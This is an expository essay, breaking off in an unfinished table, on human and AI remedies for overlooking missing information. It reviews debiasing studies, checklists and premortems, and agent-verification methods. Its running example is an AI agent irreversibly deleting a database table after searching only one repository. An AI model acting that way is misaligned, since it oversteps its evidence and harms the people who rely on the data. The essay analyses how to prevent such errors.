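Training models on a further pair of texts could separate the two forms of inheritance. Both texts would mention absences equally rarely, but the characters in one would jump to conclusions from partial records, while those in the other would look further first. If only the models trained on the first text jumped to conclusions, the cause would be people's habits of judgment rather than what they leave unsaid.

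Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining the same model on different texts "costly and unrealistic". Small models would make it affordable, but they might be too weak to use information about gaps even when they have it, as may have happened with survivorship bias. A compromise would be to continue pretraining a capable existing model on the matched texts, although the model would retain what it had already learned.

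Kamath and colleagues have come closest to such a test. They compared captions people wrote for the same photos under different instructions. Some instructions produced two to three times as much language about numbers and positions as others, and carefully worded ones also got people to mention what was absent. Further training on captions of this kind improved the models' reasoning. Changing what people write can therefore change what a model learns, at least when the model is tested on the kinds of information the new captions supply.

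## What reduces the bias in people

Reminding participants about withheld numbers reduced bias in Enke's study, and asking participants about the other side's arguments reduced it in Brenner and colleagues' study. Both prompts identified what was missing. Outside a laboratory, people may have no one who can do this for them, so they have to find the gap themselves or use a list prepared in advance.

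### Asking what is missing

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they don't know before they say how sure they are. Walters and colleagues first checked whether people who think about what they don't know are less overconfident. They had 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder answer two-option trivia questions and state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. For three of the questions, students also listed everything that made them more or less confident. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown).

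On those three questions, the students were 67.4% confident on average and got 62.2% right. For each extra point in a student's average rating, confidence was about 3 percentage points lower and overconfidence about 4 percentage points lower. Two coders judged how strongly the reasons favored the chosen answer. Their judgments explained only 2% of the variation in confidence, and adding the students' ratings of known and unknown raised this to 15%.

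This study can't show that thinking about unknowns lowers confidence, because feeling unsure may have led students to list more unknowns. Walters and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they chose who received a prompt. In the first, 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four options each. One group was told to write down two missing facts that would help them choose, such as "I don't know if a Lancer is a sedan or an SUV" for a question about engine sizes. Another group gave two reasons for an option they had rejected, an older technique known as "consider the alternative". A third group got no prompt.

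| Prompt | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The prompt to consider the alternative did not change confidence but led to more correct answers, presumably because some people realised that the option they had rejected was better. The prompt to consider the unknowns cut overconfidence by 8 points, of which 4.3 came from lower confidence and 3.7 from more correct answers. This rise in correct answers could be due to chance, so the prompt's reliable effect is smaller than 8 points.

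In the second experiment, 250 people from an online panel answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with a prompt. Considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, and considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. Everyone answered the unprompted questions first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, but either should have affected both prompt groups equally.

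Walters and colleagues describe considering the unknowns as the more effective technique. It lowered confidence more than the other prompt, though the difference was only marginally significant in the first experiment. The measure that matters is overconfidence, and the difference between the two prompts on that measure was not statistically significant in either experiment.

A prompt that lowered everyone's confidence equally would make people underconfident on topics where they were already cautious enough. To check for this, Walters and colleagues split the topics of the second experiment into two groups. In four topics, including calories and atomic weights, people were normally overconfident, and considering the unknowns reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the other five, such as distances from Kansas City, people were well calibrated or slightly underconfident,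 and the prompt barely changed their overconfidence score (from −2.6 points to −3.9).

This pattern is desirable, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two changes, 8.5 and 1.3 points, narrowly missed statistical significance. The data are also compatible with confidence falling by up to 6 points on topics where people were not overconfident to begin with.

However it is worded, the prompt also cannot help people think of things they have never learned about. Walters and colleagues call these unretrievable unknowns, as distinct from retrievable ones, which people overlook but would recognise as missing if prompted. For example, an analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons might forget to ask whether it had enriched uranium. A prompt could remind them to ask, but only if they already knew that such weapons need enriched uranium.

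If so, prompts should help experts more than novices, although Walters and colleagues did not test this. Results with shortened fault trees are consistent with the idea that knowledge helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject allowed for the missing branches better than people who knew less, though even they did not do so fully.

### Arguing the other side

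"Consider the alternative" comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Earlier studies had found that people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people pick an answer and then mostly review the evidence in its favor.

Their first experiment used general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. After ten ordinary questions, participants answered ten more, this time filling in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each option. They spent about three minutes on each of these questions. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at least 90% certain. They also got 69.7% of these questions right, compared with 62.9%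 of the ordinary ones.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested whether the improvement came from thinking harder or from thinking about contrary evidence. After choosing an answer, participants wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, probably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a contrary reason improved the match between confidence and accuracy, though less than the full grid had.

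Writing one supporting and one contrary reason did not significantly improve results, which surprised Koriat and colleagues. The contrary reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones, so participants may have stayed with their original line of thought. Asking another 44 people to write both reasons before choosing did not help either.

People found contrary reasons hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, though the result held when they were included. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the main reason for it (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Writing down contrary reasons seems to have lowered people's confidence in general without helping them tell which answers they should be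 less sure of.

Telling people to be objective reduces bias much less than asking them to consider the opposite result. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this on students who held firm views for or against the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study they dislike and end up with stronger views than before. The researchers told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

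Asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. The same was true in a second experiment, in which people chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a certain personality. Lord and colleagues also reduced the bias without any instruction, by giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. People who try to be fair can still weigh only the considerations that have come to mind, and asking them about opposite results adds one they had not thought of.

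### Asking for too many reasons

Although one contrary reason may help, *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that thinking of ten increased hindsight bias. This is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. The usual remedy is to think of ways it could have turned out differently.

Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won, and judged how likely each outcome had been. The table shows the average probability they gave to the side they were told had won. The first column is for students who were not told the outcome and judged one side or the other.

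| Experiment | Outcome unknown | Outcome known, no list | Two thoughts | Ten thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (56 students) | 44.8% | not tested | 55.3% | 75.9% |
| Second (79 students) | 48.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives thought the actual outcome more likely than students who listed two or none. Most could not reach ten. This group averaged 6.7 in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second, and rated the task as harder than the students who listed two did. Sanna and colleagues concluded that the students took this difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Schwarz and colleagues had explained their results on assertiveness in the same way.

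The result is well known but unreliable. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports the retraction of another of his papers, on how the feeling of ease affects judgments of the past. According to the journal's notice, the data were invalid and Sanna alone was responsible. The Gurkha paper is not among the retractions Retraction Watch describes, but there are reasons to doubt it too.

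Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine results from Sanna's unretracted papers, two of them from the Gurkha experiments. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, and the analysis estimated odds of about 1 in 25,000 that they would differ this much from other researchers' results by chance. Schwarz replied that he saw no reason why the pattern would not replicate, since it agrees with many other studies, and that effect sizes naturally vary with topic and population. He also said he was not present during the experiments. His argument from other studies is weaker now because Groncki and colleagues, among others, could not reproduce the original effect on assertiveness.

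Some independent evidence supports a milder version of the claim. Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006), in *Using counter-explanation to limit analysts' forecast optimism*, asked financial analysts to explain why a company's plans could fail. Analysts who gave a few explanations made less optimistic forecasts than analysts who gave none. Requiring many explanations cancelled this benefit but did not make the forecasts worse than no exercise at all. This may be because people who must fill a long list include weak reasons, which make the list less persuasive, rather than because the task felt difficult.

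The number of reasons people are told to produce may matter more than the number they actually produce. Koriat and colleagues asked participants for every reason they could find, without setting a target, and got about three per question. Participants could stop when they ran out, and their judgments improved.

Considering an alternative reduces bias more when the alternative is easy to picture. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Edward Hirt and colleagues in which people predicted the winner of a basketball division. Among people who enjoy thinking hard, those who had considered another strong team winning made less biased predictions than those who had considered a weak team winning. The benefit carried over to unrelated judgments, such as which sitcoms were best.

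The experiments by Munnich and colleagues are harder to interpret. The researchers expected people who knew a study's result to find it less surprising and more likely to replicate, but found little sign of this hindsight bias among 112 online workers or 166 students. All participants explained how the study could have turned out differently before giving their ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suggest that this removed the bias. But no group skipped the explanation, so the bias may have been weak to begin with. In an earlier study by Slovic and Fischhoff, explaining the opposite result reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

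### Generating more causes

Thinking of a contrary reason is useful when there is an obvious opposite to argue for. A person estimating how a car or a business might fail has many possibilities to consider instead, and may overlook some of them.

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo repeated the fault-tree experiment with managers in the hospitality industry, using a diagram of reasons why a restaurant might do badly. When the researchers removed branches, the managers gave too little weight to "all other problems", as the students and mechanics had before them. Asking managers to add their own causes to the shortened tree reduced this error. The exercise could work because the managers already knew about the missing causes.

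The premortem applies the same idea to plans. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The team learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly.
3. Each member spends a few minutes writing down, alone, why it failed.
4. The members take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has a full list.
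5. The leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan against the problems on the list.

In this method, members take failure as given instead of asking "what could go wrong?" Those who had doubts can voice them without seeming disloyal, since everyone has the same task. Having members write alone also keeps the first speaker from setting the direction for the rest. A group can find more gaps than any one member could, because a gap that one person would never think of may be obvious to a colleague from another department.

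Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%. Klein's article describes it as an improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes, and attributes it to research by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington. But in their 1989 paper, *Back to the Future*, Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events, then counted and classified the reasons they gave. They did not score the reasons as right or wrong, so the paper supports a claim about how many reasons people produce, not about their accuracy.

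The paper also casts doubt on the usual explanation of why the method works. Mitchell and colleagues separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, and imagining it in the past added little. On this evidence, a leader could just as well say "this plan is going to fail" as "this plan has failed".

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who critiqued it in other ways, such as by listing its drawbacks. But nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Walters and colleagues could check this because trivia questions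 have known answers. There is still no comparable evidence that teams that use premortems make better forecasts or plans.

### Checklists in surgery

All the methods so far depend on what people can think of at the time. A checklist lets someone with time and experience decide in advance what is worth checking.

The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. During these pauses, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, and checks that no sponge or needle is missing.

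In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, covering 3,733 operations before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals did not adopt the checklist at random times, and the study had no comparison group of similar hospitals without it, so other improvements over the same period, or the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching, could have contributed to the fall.

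David Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. They compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed (3.86% before and 3.82% after).

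The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit from checklists, since its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But it rules out anything close to the halving in the eight-hospital study, at least for hospitals like Ontario's. These already had fewer deaths, which left less to improve. Nearly all of them reported using the checklist almost every time, but those reports show only that staff filled in a form, which they can do without stopping to check. The eight hospitals, by contrast, had introduced the checklist with training and close attention from the researchers.

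A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, provides better evidence because surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could again have been due to chance. Together, the three studies suggest that a surgical checklist can prevent complications when staff actually use it, and that requiring one is not enough. Its effect on deaths is uncertain.

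### Checklists in diagnosis

Surgical checklists can be specific because operations follow similar steps each time. But a doctor making a diagnosis doesn't know in advance which possibility will matter. Some diagnostic checklists therefore list the diseases that can cause a given symptom, including the ones that doctors often miss. Others contain general questions about the doctor's own reasoning, such as whether anything else could explain the findings.

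Taro Shimizu and colleagues tested both kinds on medical students in Japan in 2013. The list of diseases helped students diagnose difficult cases, while the general questions did not. In an experiment published in 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognise common biases, including the habit of ending a search as soon as one abnormality turns up. Students given this general training did no better on test cases than students without it.

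Lists of diseases have not always helped. In a small 2015 trial, John Ely and Mark Graber gave them to primary-care doctors, but the doctors' error rate did not fall significantly. Justine Staal and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of checklists and related tools in 2022 and found that the average improvement in diagnosis was small. Many studies in this area use written cases, which include the relevant findings from the start, so they cannot show whether a checklist would lead a doctor to ask a question or order a test they would otherwise have left out. This may be the main way checklists help with missing information.

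### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist contains only what somebody has already thought of. It helps a surgeon who knows to ask about allergies and forgets, but not a team facing a problem missing from the list. A list can also make problems that aren't on it harder to notice. The shortened fault tree, which worked like an incomplete checklist, made a car seem more reliable to the students who used it. Someone who has ticked every box may likewise feel reassured without good reason.

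The surgical checklist partly addresses this. Before the first cut, it has the surgeon tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raise any concerns specific to the patient. These items are closer to a short premortem than to a reminder. They guarantee time to think about the unexpected, although the result still depends on what the people in the room know.

### What each remedy requires

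Suppose a human engineer, like the agent in the table example, is about to delete the table after searching one repository. She would have to do something different to apply each remedy.

| Remedy | What it gives her | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "What don't you know about this table?" | A cue | Enough knowledge to think of other readers |
| "Why might deleting it be wrong?" | A cue and a direction | A contrary reason, which people find hard to produce |
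| Premortem | A failure to explain, and colleagues' ideas | Colleagues with relevant experience, and their time |
| Checklist with "search the job scheduler" | A specific item | Time to do the search properly |
| Asking whoever runs the company's data | New information | Someone who knows, and time to wait for an answer |

If she knows that companies run scheduled jobs, a cue may be enough to make her wonder about one here, but if she has never come across them, she can learn of the possibility only from the checklist, a colleague or the data manager. She can't tell from any of these prompts whether such a job exists. With the figures used earlier, there is a 26% chance that something reads the table after a search of one repository finds nothing, however many unknowns she writes down. Writing them down can bring her own estimate closer to 26%, so that she sees the need to look further.

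Participants in the trivia experiments couldn't look anything up, so identifying unknowns could help them only by lowering their confidence. At work, people can often resolve the unknowns they identify, and they would lose most of the benefit if they listed unknowns without checking any of them.

Some deletions are too low-risk to justify the time a check takes. If a checklist requires a check for every temporary table, it will mostly waste effort, and people who find the check pointless nearly every time may start ticking the box without doing it.

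## Whether the same remedies work on models and agents

Developers can easily try any of these remedies on an agent, since a reminder or a checklist adds only a few lines to its prompt. Some remedies only make a model reason more about its context and what it learned in training. That may be enough for an agent to consider scheduled jobs before it deletes a table, but it can't find out whether this company runs any without searching or asking somebody. Other remedies make the agent take those steps.

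### Asking whether anything is missing

The most thorough test of this question comes from medicine, where AI scribes now draft notes of consultations. Three published audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often have a second model, called a judge, check each note against the transcript and report errors. Sebastian Fox and colleagues at Composo, an AI evaluation company, tested whether judges detect what a note leaves out.

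They made 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a checked list of what the transcript established, and the other was a copy with one known flaw. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

Fox and colleagues then built eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also looked for anything important missing from the note. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it did so either once or eight times with the answers combined.

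The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its complete version, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

A clinic has no complete version of a note to compare with, so it needs a judge that can tell whether a single note has an omission. The judge that did best at comparing pairs of notes flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

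Asking the judges about missing information mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. One yes-or-no judge that checked only for support flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of complete ones. When it was also asked to check for omissions, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. Combining eight answers instead of taking one helped slightly less than asking about omissions did.

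Rewording helped in one case. A judge that Composo uses in its own products was instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding one to report omissions doubled the share of flawed notes the judge flagged, from 13% to 26%, without causing more false alarms. However, the judge was already flagging 12% of complete notes, and it still did little better than chance on pairs.

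In the human experiments, asking students to rate the other side's arguments cut their bias by more than half. The students learned from that question what was missing, while the judges had to find the gap for themselves, so the two results need not conflict. Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to point to, which is also the usual explanation for models' poor scores on AbsenceBench.

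### Replacing the open question with a list of facts

Fox and colleagues got better results by no longer asking the judge whether anything was missing. Their first method works in steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by importance.
3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it.
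4. If any critical fact is absent, the method flags the note and names the fact.

The second method uses a single prompt, produced by a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The method worked only when the model could reason at length.

Fox and colleagues also tested a judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation and answered them one by one. The table compares this judge with the two methods and the best of the original eight judges.

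| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Generated checklist | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Generated checklist, stricter threshold | 16.0% | at most 10% |
| Fact list in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both fact-list methods work better than the alternatives, but they still miss most omissions. The single prompt found more omissions and cost 5 cents a note instead of 45, but it returned only a score, so someone would have to reread the whole note to find the problem.

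The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on pairs with omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. One missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes an overall impression, so a single score can easily fail to reflect it.

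Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might omit an examination finding from the examination section but mention it when explaining the diagnosis. The step-by-step method flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate alone. In 55 of the 61 cases Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader may not look for it. This is their reply to the possible objection that these notes aren't missing anything.

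The results were less clear-cut on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The two methods flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% and 44% of those in which an earlier review had found no error. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those in which the review had found no error.

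Composo has a commercial interest in better judges, and the researchers chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results. Most of the tests used one family of models. A second family was similarly weak at catching omissions when comparing pairs of notes, although one of its ordinary judges flagged single notes more often when something was missing.

### Whether physicians have the same weakness

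Fox and colleagues did not test people, but they cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they caught about the same share of the factual errors, so they were not especially prone to missing omissions.

If that comparison holds, the models' special difficulty with omissions probably did not come from imitating people. Fox and colleagues call the comparison "indicative only" because the task and the texts were different. The physicians also worked without the source document, while the judges had the full transcript. Lacking a source makes both kinds of error harder to catch and could hide a difference between them. A fair test would give physicians the same transcripts and notes as the judges.

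### Telling a model to abstain

Another way to ask for caution is to tell a model not to answer unless its evidence is sufficient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer, and in another, one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, a passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song.

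When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. But they answered an average of 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Without the instruction, they answered 58.2% of the questions with a misleading passage. Making the models reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the share they answered only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

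The instruction also made the models answer less often when the passages contained the right answer, from 91.7% of questions without it to 79.3% with it. Almost half of the answers lost this way would have been correct.

An agent can mistake an incomplete search for sufficient evidence. For example, finding that "No program in this repository reads the table" can seem to settle whether anything reads it. An instruction to stop when evidence is missing may do little in such cases, because the agent appears to have the evidence it needs.

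Setiawan also had the models answer each question from memory and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one based on the passage. That cut the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%, but also cut the share they answered from good passages to 33.4%. A second, independent search might do better, but Setiawan leaves that to future work. Larger models might also recognise more of the planted errors.

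### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang (2026) tested a version of this on six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The models gave five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Jhang then compared the weighted average with a single direct estimate.

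The first round covered five biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set for an effect to matter, and it was an increase in error.

A later round separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them to average the estimates. Asking for several estimates with weights, rather than without, raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. On questions that describe the same thing in positive or negative terms, it raised the error by 2.05 points and the gap between answers to the two wordings by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed these figures by less than 0.1 point, so the harm came from asking for the weights, which changed the estimates themselves.

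The human technique may not transfer to models, partly because a person's second guess usually comes later and draws on different memories. A model's five estimates come from one response, and each depends on those before it. In one of Jhang's examples, a model that had put a probability at 2% when asked directly gave five estimates between 0.5% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Guesses that all rest on the same evidence also can't reveal that some evidence is missing.

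### Arguing the other side

The simplest version of "consider the opposite" for a model is a follow-up question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o the title question after it had answered. In one case, the model explained the "too much choice" effect, in which people offered more options are less likely to choose or to be satisfied, but left out a large meta-analysis that found an average effect of practically zero. When asked whether it could be wrong, it immediately brought up the controversy over the effect.

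In another case, the model chose an answer to a question about a disorder of an organ that doesn't exist, even though "I don't know" was an option. After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disorder seemed to be fictional. Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results.

These examples suggest that models often have relevant information that their first answer leaves out. Asking "Could you be wrong?" helps people in the same situation. But Hills chose cases where the first answer had a flaw. The question might raise just as many doubts about a good answer, and the demonstrations do not measure whether the final answers are more accurate overall.

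Agents can go further than people answering trivia questions, because they can check their doubts. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, built a method called BlackSwan on this idea. Before any action that changes something, the agent does the following:

1. It writes down what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways the action could be wrong.
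3. It checks each suspicion against what it has already seen, or by looking something up without changing anything.
4. If any suspicion proves true, it drops the action and proposes another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Suppose someone asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still split the bill incorrectly, because one guest cancelled by message. It would not find that message by looking for evidence that supports its answer, but it might by asking how the guest list could be wrong.

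On the harder tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% as a plain agent and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, which looks up the conditions for an action before approving it, reached 69.8% with the same model in its own paper and 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it. BlackSwan also improved the results of three other models, raising the weakest from 12.2% to 27.6% and the strongest from 77.5% to 83.5%.

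The researchers also separated the effect of looking for errors from the effect of writing the suspicions down first. The table shows the share of harder tasks the model completed with extended reasoning switched off.

| What the agent asks | Writes its list before checking | Decides what to check as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

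Looking for errors helped only when the agent committed to a list of possible errors before it checked anything. Similarly, people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it did no better than usual. An agent that comes up with doubts while checking may pick ones it can easily dismiss.

The look-ups seem to be essential in tasks like these. In the ACCORD experiments, an agent that criticised its own actions without looking anything up completed slightly fewer tasks than it did without the self-criticism. BlackSwan made 0.76 new look-ups per check on tasks it completed and 0.91 on tasks it failed, while ACCORD made about 0.3 on both.

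BlackSwan shares a weakness with ACCORD, which is that the agent goes ahead if it can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. The agent could correctly suspect that a program in a repository it can't open reads the table, and delete the table anyway. Oh and colleagues included this rule for doubts that only the action itself can settle, such as whether the network will fail. For an irreversible action, a doubt that someone else could settle should be a reason to stop and ask.

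The method also examines only the actions an agent proposes, so it can easily miss a step that the agent never thought of. Omitted steps remained the most common error. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, and ACCORD left 24.9.

### Premortems

A premortem for a model means having it consider what could go wrong before it answers. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms, work out their consequences and set limits for the answer before writing it. One test used requests that encourage a model to break professional rules in medicine, finance or law. Three other models rated the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

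| Model | No special prompt | Ordinary safety instruction | Listing harms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.15 | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | 2.64 | 2.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.12 | 2.39 | 2.02 |

Listing harms worked better than an ordinary safety instruction for all three models. Training the models on examples of this kind of reasoning reduced the harm scores further. However, most people could see the danger just by reading the requests. The test shows that a premortem can make a model consider risks it can already identify, but not that it helps an agent discover a hidden fact.

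A premortem for an agent would review its plan. *PreFlect* (2026) prompts a model to check the plan against a list of known error types and revise it before carrying it out. The model may report at most two errors, and only ones that would make the task fail. This limit should prevent the weak objections that people produce when they have to fill a long list.

Part of the human method probably won't transfer, because it relies on colleagues who know different things. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one wasn't trained on a certain kind of program, the others weren't either. Giving each copy access to different records would be closer to having such colleagues, because each could then find facts the others can't.

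### Checklists

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a checklist on cooking plans. Six models wrote step-by-step plans for 100 recipes, and a program simulated each plan, looking in particular for latent failures, which do not stop the plan but spoil the result or cause a hazard. Typical examples were leaving the oven on and cutting salad vegetables on a board that had held raw chicken.

In one version, the model drafted a plan and then revised it with a checklist that covered food safety, appliances, missing steps and other common problems. In another, it predicted each step's effects before adding the step to the plan, looked for hazards, and changed the step if necessary. The table shows how many of the 100 plans had at least one latent failure.

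| Model | Plain prompt | Checklist afterwards | Prediction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 |

The checklist worked well for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for the other models. The total number of failures rose slightly for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models could not review a whole plan reliably, and that the extra work made their plans worse.

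The paper concludes that prediction at each step is much better than the checklist, which is true of failures that stop a plan, such as trying to pick up an egg with full hands. For latent failures, the two approaches did about equally well on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and differences of three or four plans in 100 could be chance.

Both prompts worked without giving the models new information, because the models already knew that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board and only had to apply that knowledge. In AppWorld, however, an agent can't infer from general knowledge that a particular guest cancelled dinner. This probably explains why reviewing a plan without look-ups helped with cooking but not with the apps.

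New information also doesn't help if it is unrelated to the problem. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 carry out its plan one step at a time and see the result of each step, failures that stop the plan almost disappeared. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, because the feedback didn't reveal them and the agent took more steps that could go wrong. Similarly, when an agent deletes a table, the feedback shows only that the command succeeded.

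Specific checks seem to help more than general ones. GPT-5.4's latent failures stayed about the same (1.13 per plan) when it only tracked what each step changed, but fell by half, to 0.55, when it only looked for hazards. Medical students also did better with a list of diseases to consider than with general questions about their reasoning.

General warnings about bias have had mixed results on models. Huang and colleagues found that such warnings made models' choices depend much less on the order of the options. But the warnings lowered accuracy by about 4 points on judgment tasks, such as making an estimate after seeing an irrelevant number.

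A model can also write its own checklist, but the judge that did so for clinical notes flagged half of the complete notes. A checklist for people benefits from being short and from its author's experience. A model can produce 25 plausible items in seconds, and many of them may not matter.

### Three safeguards for the database table

Suppose the agent has searched one repository, found no program that reads the table, and is about to delete it. A company could add any of these safeguards:

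- An open question: "Before you delete this table, is there anything important you might be missing?"
- A closed checklist: "Have you searched every repository, the job scheduler and all saved reports for the table's name? Quote the result of each search. If you have not done one of them, do not delete the table."
- A required look-up: the delete command itself fetches a log of everything that has read the table in the past 40 days, and refuses to run if it finds anything.

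The table sets out what each safeguard would probably catch, judging by the studies above.

| Why the agent would wrongly delete the table | Open question | Closed checklist | Required look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
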